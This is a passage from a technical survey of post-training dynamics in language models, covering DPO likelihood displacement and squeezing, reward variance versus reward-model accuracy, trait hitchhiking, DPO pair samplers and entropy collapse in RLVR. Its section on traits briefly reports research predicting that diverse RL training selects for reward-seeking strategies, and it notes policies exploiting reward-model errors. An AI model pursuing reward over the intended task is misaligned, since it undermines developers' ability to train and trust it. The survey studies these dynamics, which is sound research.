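Rejecting the most likely token spreads its probability over the others, but rejecting a token that already has very low probability lowers the probability of every token except the most likely one. Ren and Sutherland call the second case the squeezing effect. They expect it to be strongest in off-policy DPO, where other models or people wrote the responses, because the rejected responses are then more likely to have low probability under the model being trained.

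*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends this analysis, uses it to explain why the preferred response's probability may fall only late in training. It notes that DPO makes the rejected response less likely, so each further push acts on a less probable response and the squeezing effect grows stronger. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a corresponding curve in which the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout.

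DPO gives a pair's gradient less weight as the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, but often not much less. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap has to widen by about 30 nats before the weight drops to a tenth of its starting value.

### Does squeezing explain displacement?

Razin and colleagues object that the push towards the preferred response cancels the squeezing. In the one-token case, the push against the rejected token adds the vector of current probabilities to the logits, and the push towards the preferred token subtracts it. This leaves the tabular update, which can't lower the preferred token's probability. Ren and Sutherland accept this for identical contexts, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ.

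After two responses diverge, the push against the rejected one acts at positions that the preferred one never reaches. It can lower the preferred response's probability only through weights shared with other positions. The proof for a classifier with one input doesn't cover this effect. The push towards the preferred response also spreads through shared weights.

The single-prompt experiments count more directly against squeezing as the only cause. After SFT, Llama-3-8B gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99, making it the most likely token besides the rejected one. Squeezing always raises the probability of such a token, yet the probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03. The refusal experiments are also hard to explain by squeezing, because the models wrote both responses themselves. Squeezing could still have contributed later in training, once DPO had made the rejected responses unlikely.

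Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's HH dataset or UltraFeedback. They then tracked the log-probabilities of other kinds of response, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and scrambled words. During DPO, the log-probability of the preferred response fell more slowly than those of its paraphrases, while that of the rejected response fell faster than those of its paraphrases. Paraphrases of the preferred response also fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one. This ordering would be expected from a policy with shared features, but not from a tabular policy.

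Almost all the log-probabilities the researchers tracked fell. To find where the probability went, they took the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response and summed these values. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, a larger rise than the preferred response's own log-probability had during SFT, from −130 to −90. Longer SFT before DPO made the later falls steeper, as the researchers expected, because it made the starting distribution more peaked.

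The rising total shows that next-token distributions became more concentrated, but it doesn't identify a response that gained probability. The model's most likely token at each position depends on the preceding words of the preferred response, not on its own earlier choices, so these tokens may not form a coherent text.

Their theory also suggested the unusual remedy of training on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones during SFT, so that the rejected responses are no longer very unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. They tried this with Qwen1.5-1.8B and had two language models compare the results with those of the usual procedure.

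| DPO epochs | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new procedure was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, which is good evidence that the starting probability of the rejected response matters. The most-likely-token total also rose more slowly, as predicted. But squeezing isn't the only possible explanation for the result. Making the rejected response more likely usually shrinks its gradient $g^-$, so the general one-step formula also predicts less displacement.

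### Which responses gain

The simple accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for third responses, meaning those other than the preferred and dispreferred ones. A tabular policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Squeezing shifts probability toward whichever responses were already most likely. In a log-linear policy, a third response $z$ becomes more likely if $(\phi(x,z)-\bar\phi)^\top(\phi^+-\phi^-)$ is positive, so close paraphrases of the preferred response should become more or less likely along with it.

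*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the effect of a single gradient step on one preference pair. The preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. Variants of the preferred response with synonyms swapped or punctuation changed also became more likely. The small effect on unrelated responses fits a tabular policy, but the effect on the variants requires shared features. The paper suggests that this spillover could lead to displacement.

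Ren and Sutherland saw the probability of paraphrases fall after longer training, so a one-step result doesn't predict the whole run. A late fall is not specific to squeezing, because it can also happen in a log-linear policy. There the features stay fixed, but their average under the policy, $\bar\phi$, moves as probability shifts towards responses further along the trained direction. If $\bar\phi$ passes the preferred response's features in that direction, the preferred response starts to lose probability after an early rise. This happens, for example, when the features are 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the rejected one and 3 for a third that starts with a probability of 0.05.

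Razin and colleagues do not settle the question for long responses. Their formula for a third response contains coefficients whose signs depend on the next-token probabilities along both texts, and they found no general rule for those signs. They could classify the result as harmful or harmless only in settings such as refusals, where the kinds of response are easy to tell apart.

### Losses and optimizers that prevent the fall

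The simplest fix adds a term $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ to the loss. By the one-step formula, the preferred response then rises if

$$\lambda>\beta\,\sigma(-u_\theta)\left(\frac{g^{+\top}g^-}{\|g^+\|^2}-1\right).$$

In the example with features 1, 0 and 3, this requires $\lambda>1.5\beta$ at the start. But $\theta$ is the policy's only weight, and lowering it to make the preferred response more likely also makes the rejected response the more likely of the two. No loss can both raise the preferred response's probability and keep it above the rejected response's in that policy. With more weights, some update direction raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, unless their gradients are exactly parallel. Displacement in a large transformer is therefore probably due more to the direction of the DPO update than to a lack of capacity.

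*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) perturbs the weights to look for directions that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The paper argues that pairs of similar responses can provide useful local information even when they are unsuitable for DPO's loss, whereas filtering by CHES discards them.

Several other methods weaken the push against the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to gradients that stay too large for rejected responses the model already rejects easily. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the learning rate when the rejected response is already unlikely, which restored stable updates and preserved entropy in its reproduction of Ren and Sutherland's classifier examples. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy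 Intelligent Systems* uses prior knowledge to weaken the push and reports much less squeezing.

Another option is to change the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance and identifies which ones keep the optimization tractable and stable. *ACPO* (2026) applies asymmetric constraints to counteract displacement in vision-language models. *LeanPO* (2025) addresses displacement in models that handle video and argues that repetition between frames makes it worse.

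*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the squeezing argument to reinforcement learning. Its formula describes lowering a wrong token's probability rather than its log-probability, which multiplies the update by that probability. The update is therefore close to zero when the token is already unlikely, so lowering such tokens, which causes the most squeezing in DPO, causes much less here.

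Reducing the weight on the rejected response helps whether squeezing or the alignment of output vectors is the cause, so a successful fix is weak evidence for the theory that inspired it. A sharper test would be to train copies of one model on pairs chosen so that the two explanations predict gains for different tokens, then measure which tokens become more likely.

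## How rewards and sampling set the speed of learning

Policy-gradient training slows down when a model's own responses all earn nearly the same reward. The math behind this covers transformers as well as tabular policies, and experiments on language models show an effect in the same direction. Guarantees of fast learning are harder to transfer. Those discussed here have been proved only for tabular policies, and for DPO, the supporting experiments on language models measured final scores, not speed.

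### Why equal rewards stop the gradient

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward $V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$ by following its gradient. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Subtracting $V$ changes nothing because, as in the analysis of GRPO, the log-probability gradients average to zero over the policy's own responses. If every response the policy is likely to write earns about $V$, almost nothing is left. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this precise:

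$$\|\nabla V\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}.$$

This argument needs only a differentiable policy. The second factor stays bounded as long as the logits can't change arbitrarily fast with the weights. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, because its gradient is zero at the reference policy.

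For a tabular policy, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score of response $y$ is $\pi_y(r_y-V)$, where $\pi_y$ is the response's probability, $r_y$ is its reward, and $V$ is the policy's average reward. The gradient is small if the reward is close to average or if the policy rarely produces the response, so an excellent response with a probability of one in a million has almost no effect. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This variance is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time.

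### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Accuracy, the usual score for a reward model, is the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. It ignores how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a tabular policy has four possible responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
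| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | one in a million | −1 | −1.00 | −0.80 |

The accurate reward model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the inaccurate one ranks only three correctly. Both models' rewards span the full range from −1 to 1, but the accurate model uses nearly all of that range to separate D from the rest, and the starting policy almost never generates D. The accurate model's reward variance under that policy is therefore 0.0011, compared with 0.34 for the inaccurate model.

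With exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty, training with the accurate reward model takes about 30 times as long as with the inaccurate one to raise the average true reward from 0.3 to 0.8. Training with the true reward itself takes about three times as long. The inaccurate model is faster because it scores C far above every other response, and its mistakes concern responses that will lose probability anyway. If it had scored A highest instead, training would have quickly shifted probability to the wrong response.

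### Which theorems need a tabular policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into three theorems. The first covers any autoregressive policy (one that writes a token at a time), including a transformer. It says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

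where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ the starting policy. This applies both to the reward used in training and to the true reward. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

A small initial gradient isn't enough to prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly during training. Razin and colleagues show that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, which rules out such rapid growth.

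In their second theorem, they prove that for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. In the third, they prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. For example, one reward model might reward only a response that policy A sometimes produces and policy B almost never does, while the other might reward only a response that B sometimes produces and A almost never does.

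Both of these results assume a tabular policy only to prove that learning is fast. Slow learning follows from low reward variance, which a perfectly accurate reward model can also produce for a transformer. Proving that training is fast is harder because the RLHF objective isn't concave even for a tabular policy, and the proof has to track the policy throughout training.

The theorem's upper bound on training time is also too loose to be useful for real text. It is proportional to $1/\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is a sufficiently good response. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so this factor is about $10^{30}$. Language models learn in far fewer steps than that, presumably because raising the probability of one good response also raises the probability of many similar ones, which doesn't happen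 in a tabular policy.

### Reward models for Pythia and Llama

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback. They fitted five reward models to comparisons between responses, varying the share that compared the starting policy's own responses rather than UltraFeedback's, which other models wrote. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores without changing how it ranked responses. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

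| Reward used for training | Variance under the starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
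| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others sampled for the same prompt, and ran each configuration three times. Training on the compressed true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, as the policy exploited their errors.

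The next table shows how well each property predicted the rise in reward after one epoch. Pearson correlations measure how linear the relationship is, and Spearman correlations compare only the rankings.

| Property of the reward model | Training reward: Pearson | Training reward: Spearman | True reward: Pearson | True reward: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.714 |
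| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.762 | 0.143 | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | −0.933 | −0.943 | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Variance averaged with both accuracies | 0.676 | 0.886 | 0.940 | 0.828 |

Variance predicted the rise in the training reward almost perfectly, but its link to the true reward is less certain. The rank correlations are consistent with a sample of only six data points, and about 7% of random orderings of six items would give a rank correlation of 0.714 or more.

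The evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy also depends on one artificial case. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the five fitted reward models identically, so comparing those models can't separate the two explanations. Razin and colleagues separated them with the compressed true reward, which they built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. This case shows convincingly that accuracy isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show how often variance is the limiting factor for reward models that developers train in practice.

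These experiments support only the direction of the effect that the theory predicts. The first theorem gives a minimum time, but the constants in this bound depend on the network and the length of its responses, so the theorem gives no numbers to compare with the measured curves.

In experiments testing the third theorem, several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models were trained with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. As predicted, the reward model that raised the true reward the most depended on the starting policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, produced the highest reward variance for every starting policy and the largest rise in its own reward. However, it was too inaccurate for that rise to carry over to the true reward.

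### Can developers just scale the rewards up?

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the reward variance by 100, but this may not speed up learning. Razin and colleagues warn that it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and rescaling didn't change their results in preliminary experiments.

Common training methods already do some rescaling. GRPO in its usual form divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and Adam largely cancels a uniform change in the size of the gradient. A reward model that shrank all reward differences by the same factor might therefore do little harm beyond making the KL penalty relatively stronger. The theorems assume plain gradient ascent with exact gradients, so they cover neither method, but Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison across starting models with GRPO and say that the implications of their theory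 apply to it too. The harder cases are probably those in which most groups contain no informative difference to enlarge, for example because every answer in the group is wrong.

### Traits that rise along with reward

Reward isn't the only average that training moves. Let $z_y$ be any property of a response, such as its length or whether it contains an apology, and let $\bar z$ be its average under the policy. When a tabular policy follows the policy gradient in very small steps,

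$$\frac{d\bar z}{dt}=\sum_y\pi_y^2\,(z_y-\bar z)(r_y-V).$$

This resembles the covariance between the trait and the reward, but the squared probabilities give extra weight to common responses. As a result, the trait can decline even when its covariance with the reward is positive. If A, B and C in the earlier example have training rewards of −0.5, −1 and 1, the training reward has a correlation of about 0.35 with the true reward, yet the average true reward falls at first. This happens because B is a fairly good response that the policy often writes, and training lowers its probability faster than it raises that of the rarer C.

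An exact formula, known in biology as the Price equation, avoids this problem by using the actual change in probabilities:

$$\bar z_{\text{new}}-\bar z_{\text{old}}=\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},\,z_y\right).$$

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) checked the formula on a small tabular policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers varied how strongly a trait correlated with that quality. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, although they were not part of the reward, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. In small language models solving GSM8K problems, the initial correlation was associated with whether a trait became more or less common, but the size and path of the change differed between traits.

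The Price equation holds for every policy, so its accuracy on a language model doesn't show that the model behaves like a tabular policy. The real prediction is that a correlation measured before training will forecast the direction in which the trait later changes. So far, the correlation seems to forecast that direction but not the size of the change.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, addresses the same question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes the same effect from a toy model, in which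 reasoning about reward comes to dominate the policy if training is diverse enough, even when its starting probability is very low.

The starting policy also affects the speed of learning. If two responses earn the same above-average reward, the tabular gradient raises the score of the more probable one faster, so its lead grows. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" effect. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for RLVR, but with a kernel that links the updates of different responses. In a transformer, rewarding a common solution may therefore also raise the probability of a rare one that resembles it.

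### Choosing pairs to speed up DPO

DPO learns from comparisons, so its speed depends on which pairs of responses it sees. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyzed this for tabular policies with exact gradients. They measured the error in each reward gap,

$$\delta(y,y')=\big[r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big],$$

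where $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward. They then asked how fast the error shrinks under three ways of sampling pairs.

Each pair pushes its two responses' scores apart by an amount proportional to the difference between the true preference probability and the policy's. To first order, that difference is $\sigma'(u)\,\delta$, where $u$ is the true reward gap and $\sigma'$ the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is $1/4$ at a gap of zero and smaller elsewhere, so pairs with large gaps correct their errors too slowly. A sampler can compensate by showing each pair in proportion to

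$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(u)}=2+e^{u}+e^{-u}.$$

Uniformly random pairs contribute the constant 2, and pairs with one response sampled in proportion to $e^{r^*}$ and the other in proportion to $e^{-r^*}$ contribute the rest. With the right learning rate, one step then cancels the whole first-order error, leaving only terms of order $\delta^2$. Shi and colleagues also analyzed a practical version that replaces the true reward with the implicit reward.

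With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove these upper limits on the error:

| Gradient steps | Uniform sampling | Mixture using the true reward | Mixture using the implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | $0.588^{T}$ | $0.5^{\,2^T-1}$ | $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$ |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | $5\times10^{-10}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ |

Uniform sampling converges linearly, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. The mixtures converge quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. A lower bound for a task with three responses shows that uniform sampling can't do better than linear convergence.

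The practical difference is smaller than it looks in the table. When reward gaps are at most 1, the sigmoid's slope stays between 0.197 and 0.25, so uniform sampling removes at least 78% of the error at each step near the solution.

Noise weakens the result further. When gradients have random errors of size $\sigma_g < 1/576$, Shi and colleagues prove that the mixtures converge linearly to a floor, bringing the typical error down to $14\sigma_g$ in about $\log(1/\sigma_g)$ steps. They don't prove that uniform sampling does worse with noise, although it did in their simulations. Language models always train on noisy gradients, so the quadratic rate might never appear.

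### From the table to a language model

Nobody can usefully sample uniformly from all possible texts, since nearly all of them are gibberish. Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. Some pairs then consist of two ordinary samples from $\pi_\theta$. In the others, the two responses come from distributions proportional to

$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}.$$

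These distributions over whole responses are also intractable, so the method mixes the two models' logits at each token. This is the same token-by-token scaling used to approximate a different $\beta$, with $\lambda=1.5$ for one response and $\lambda=0.5$ for the other, and it is inexact for the same reason. Shi and colleagues justify it by showing that the whole-response and token-by-token versions give the highest score to the same response. Their result does not cover the probabilities of the other responses, which matter when the method samples at random.

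They trained for three rounds on prompts from Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, and from a second set called Iterative-Prompt. In each round the model wrote new pairs of responses and an existing reward model labelled them. These are win rates against the reference model on test prompts, averaged over three random seeds and judged by the same reward model:

| Method | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
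|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 70.4 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| On-policy DPO | 71.0 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| One response from each model | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 84.4 |

Most of the headline 7.4-point gain on Safe-RLHF, from 73.3% to 80.7%, has nothing to do with the predicted difference in rates. On-policy DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy, accounts for 5.0 points, and it counts as uniform sampling in the theory, just as ordinary DPO does. The mixture could explain at most the remaining 2.4 points. On Iterative-Prompt, the mixture led on-policy DPO by 0.9 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.7 between seeds.

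### Does a better final score show faster convergence?

A final score alone does not establish how fast a method converged. A method can finish ahead because it started with better data or settled on a better policy, even if its error never shrank at a quadratic rate. New samples from the current policy can also improve coverage, an advantage separate from the convergence rate.

In the tabular theory, all three samplers approach the same optimum, so the gaps between their scores should shrink as training continues. On Safe-RLHF, however, the mixed sampler's lead over on-policy DPO grew from 0.9 points in round 2 to 2.4 in round 3. Both methods may still have been far from converging, or they may have been approaching different policies, which a misspecified policy class would allow. On Iterative-Prompt, the method that samples one response from each model led after round 2 but fell behind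 in round 3. Each round includes many gradient steps, so neither result is much evidence about the error after each step.

Shi and colleagues knew the reward behind every label, so they could have tested the rate theorem directly by computing $\delta$ on a fixed set of response pairs throughout training and plotting its logarithm against the number of steps. Linear convergence would give a straight line and quadratic convergence a curve that bends sharply downwards, until noise or misspecification stops $\delta$ from falling. If $\delta$ stopped falling at about the same time for all the samplers, the rate theorem would be irrelevant to language models, even if the mixed sampler still produced the best final policy.

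## Predicting the loss of entropy

Language models usually become much more certain of their next token during RLVR, and a formula derived for tabular policies explains roughly why. The formula predicts fairly well whether an update will raise or lower entropy. A version of it ranks entropy changes after individual tokens moderately well but doesn't predict their size. Methods built on the formula keep entropy higher, but their effect on accuracy is less consistent. One of these methods probably acts on different tokens from those its designers emphasize.

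### Entropy and exploration

The entropy of a policy after the text $s$ is

$$H(s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The entropy $H(s)$ is zero when the model is certain of the next token and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely, so $e^{H(s)}$ acts as an effective number of choices. Researchers usually report the average of $H(s)$ over the model's own responses.

A model with almost no entropy writes nearly the same response each time it sees a given prompt. It can't discover a better response by sampling, and many GRPO groups give no gradient. Accuracy may still be high, so the damage appears mainly in pass@k and in later training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a set of tool-use tasks, or in the reverse order. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned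 the second task much less well than models that had kept their entropy.

### One gradient step on a tabular policy

Raising the logit $z_a$ of one token changes the entropy at a rate of $-\pi_a(\log\pi_a+H)$. Since the average of $\log\pi$ is $-H$, a set of small logit changes $\Delta z$ gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi_a(\log\pi_a+H)\,\Delta z_a=-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\;\Delta z_a\big).$$

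Entropy falls when the update favors tokens that are already likely. The tabular policy gradient, as before, changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi_aA_a$, where the advantage $A_a$ is the token's reward minus the average. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\;\pi_aA_a\big).$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, state this as a theorem.

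Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. One token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If the rewarded token is A, the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, and the logits change by $0.21\eta$, $-0.14\eta$ and $-0.07\eta$. The table compares the formula with the exact change in entropy.

| Rewarded token | Predicted, $\eta=1$ | Exact, $\eta=1$ | Predicted, $\eta=10$ | Exact, $\eta=10$ |
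|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.7) | −0.099 | −0.102 | −0.986 | −0.704 |
| B (0.2) | +0.066 | +0.062 | +0.665 | −0.167 |
| C (0.1) | +0.032 | +0.032 | +0.321 | +0.252 |

At $\eta=1$ the formula is within about 7% of the exact change. At $\eta=10$ it predicts that rewarding A will remove more entropy than the policy has. It also predicts that rewarding B will raise the entropy, when in fact the entropy falls because such a large step makes B the dominant token. Many small steps rewarding B would also end with B dominant and lower entropy, but the entropy would rise first. A tabular policy eventually loses all its entropy if the same token is always right, no matter which token it is, so the formula's prediction for one step can't be extended to the whole run.

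### Measuring the covariance

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

To test the formula, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using each batch for only one update. The covariance was positive throughout and entropy kept falling. Both the covariance and the rate of fall started large and then shrank. The covariance was also higher on easy prompts. This makes sense if the starting model already gives right answers more probability than wrong ones, because training then mostly strengthens what the model was already likely to write.

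Cui and colleagues write in their abstract that the two quantities "matched exactly", but their evidence is two curves with similar shapes. They treated each whole response as one action and divided its log-probability by its length, but averaged the entropy over tokens. The comparison leaves the constant of proportionality free, so it can't test the predicted size. It is also a weak test of direction, because neither quantity changed sign during the run.

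### Trading entropy for accuracy

They also found that a simple curve related average entropy $H$ to performance $R$ on test problems:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

Performance therefore fell linearly as the effective number of choices rose. For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, followed about the same curve. The curve predicts a performance ceiling of $b-a$, reached when the entropy $H$ is zero.

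The covariance formula doesn't imply this curve because it doesn't cover performance on test problems. Using the curve to predict performance at a later step also requires the entropy at that step, so early training alone gives only the ceiling on performance.

Cui and colleagues restrict the relation to training without entropy control and say it may not be universal. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues showed that the ceiling isn't a fixed limit of the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus adjusted to keep entropy near its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and passed that of ordinary GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench to +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests instruction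 following.

### Where the tabular assumption enters

The first step of the derivation, $\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,\Delta z)$, holds for any softmax policy if the logit changes are small. Only the second step, which sets $\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi_aA_a$, needs a tabular policy. In a transformer trained by plain gradient ascent, every context in the batch can change the logits in every other:

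$$\Delta z_a(s)\approx\eta\sum_{s'}\sum_bK_{ab}(s,s')\,\pi(b\mid s')\,A(s',b).$$

Here $K_{ab}(s,s')$ is the entry of the empirical neural tangent kernel for token $a$ after $s$ and token $b$ after $s'$. The tabular formula sets it to 1 when $a=b$ and $s=s'$, and to 0 otherwise.

This can matter even if only the output layer is trainable. We can add a second context to the example in which A is correct, with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. If both hidden states have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.61, the average that Tomihari found in Pythia-2.8B, the update from the first context lowers that context's entropy by $0.099\eta$ but raises the second's by $0.039\eta$. The tabular formula predicts no change in the second context, because nothing there earned a reward.

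Petrenko and colleagues give a more general formula for an update from a single context:

$$\Delta H(s)\approx-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\,(\log\pi(a'\mid s)+H(s))\,u_a^\top u_{a'}\big],\qquad u_a=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

They recover the simpler form by assuming that gradients for different tokens are orthogonal, and use that form to explain how several algorithms behave. Their general formula allows tokens in one context to share weights, but leaves out the effect of one context on another. Researchers could measure that effect by updating a model on one context at a time and recording the entropy in the others.

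The theorem also assumes that advantages average to zero in each context, which *CE-GPPO* (2025) makes explicit in its derivation. GRPO's advantages don't have to average to zero, because all the tokens in a response share one advantage. After a serious mistake, for example, nearly every possible next token may have a negative advantage.

### Predicting changes after individual tokens

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared predicted and actual entropy changes token by token. Their estimate for a sampled token with probability $\pi$ is

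$$\Omega=-\frac{\eta}{L}\,\rho\,A\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi+H),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the group of responses and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO ignores a token once $\rho$ has moved too far in the direction that the advantage favors, which is called clipping, and $\Omega$ is then zero.

They compared this with the score that Cui and colleagues use to choose tokens in their interventions:

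$$\big(\log\pi_i-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\overline A\big),$$

where the bars are averages over all tokens in the batch. This table gives each method's correlation with the actual change.

| Model | Batch score, Pearson | Batch score, rank | Hao et al., Pearson | Hao et al., rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
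| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The batch score is almost useless for predicting individual changes. Hao and colleagues blame the averaging over the batch, because a token's effect on entropy depends on how likely it is compared with the alternatives in its own context, not with tokens elsewhere in the batch. The tabular assumption can't be the main reason, because Hao and colleagues make it too. The batch score also comes from the formula for natural policy gradient, which rescales the update and so removes the factor $\pi_a$ from the covariance. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely use that method on language models.

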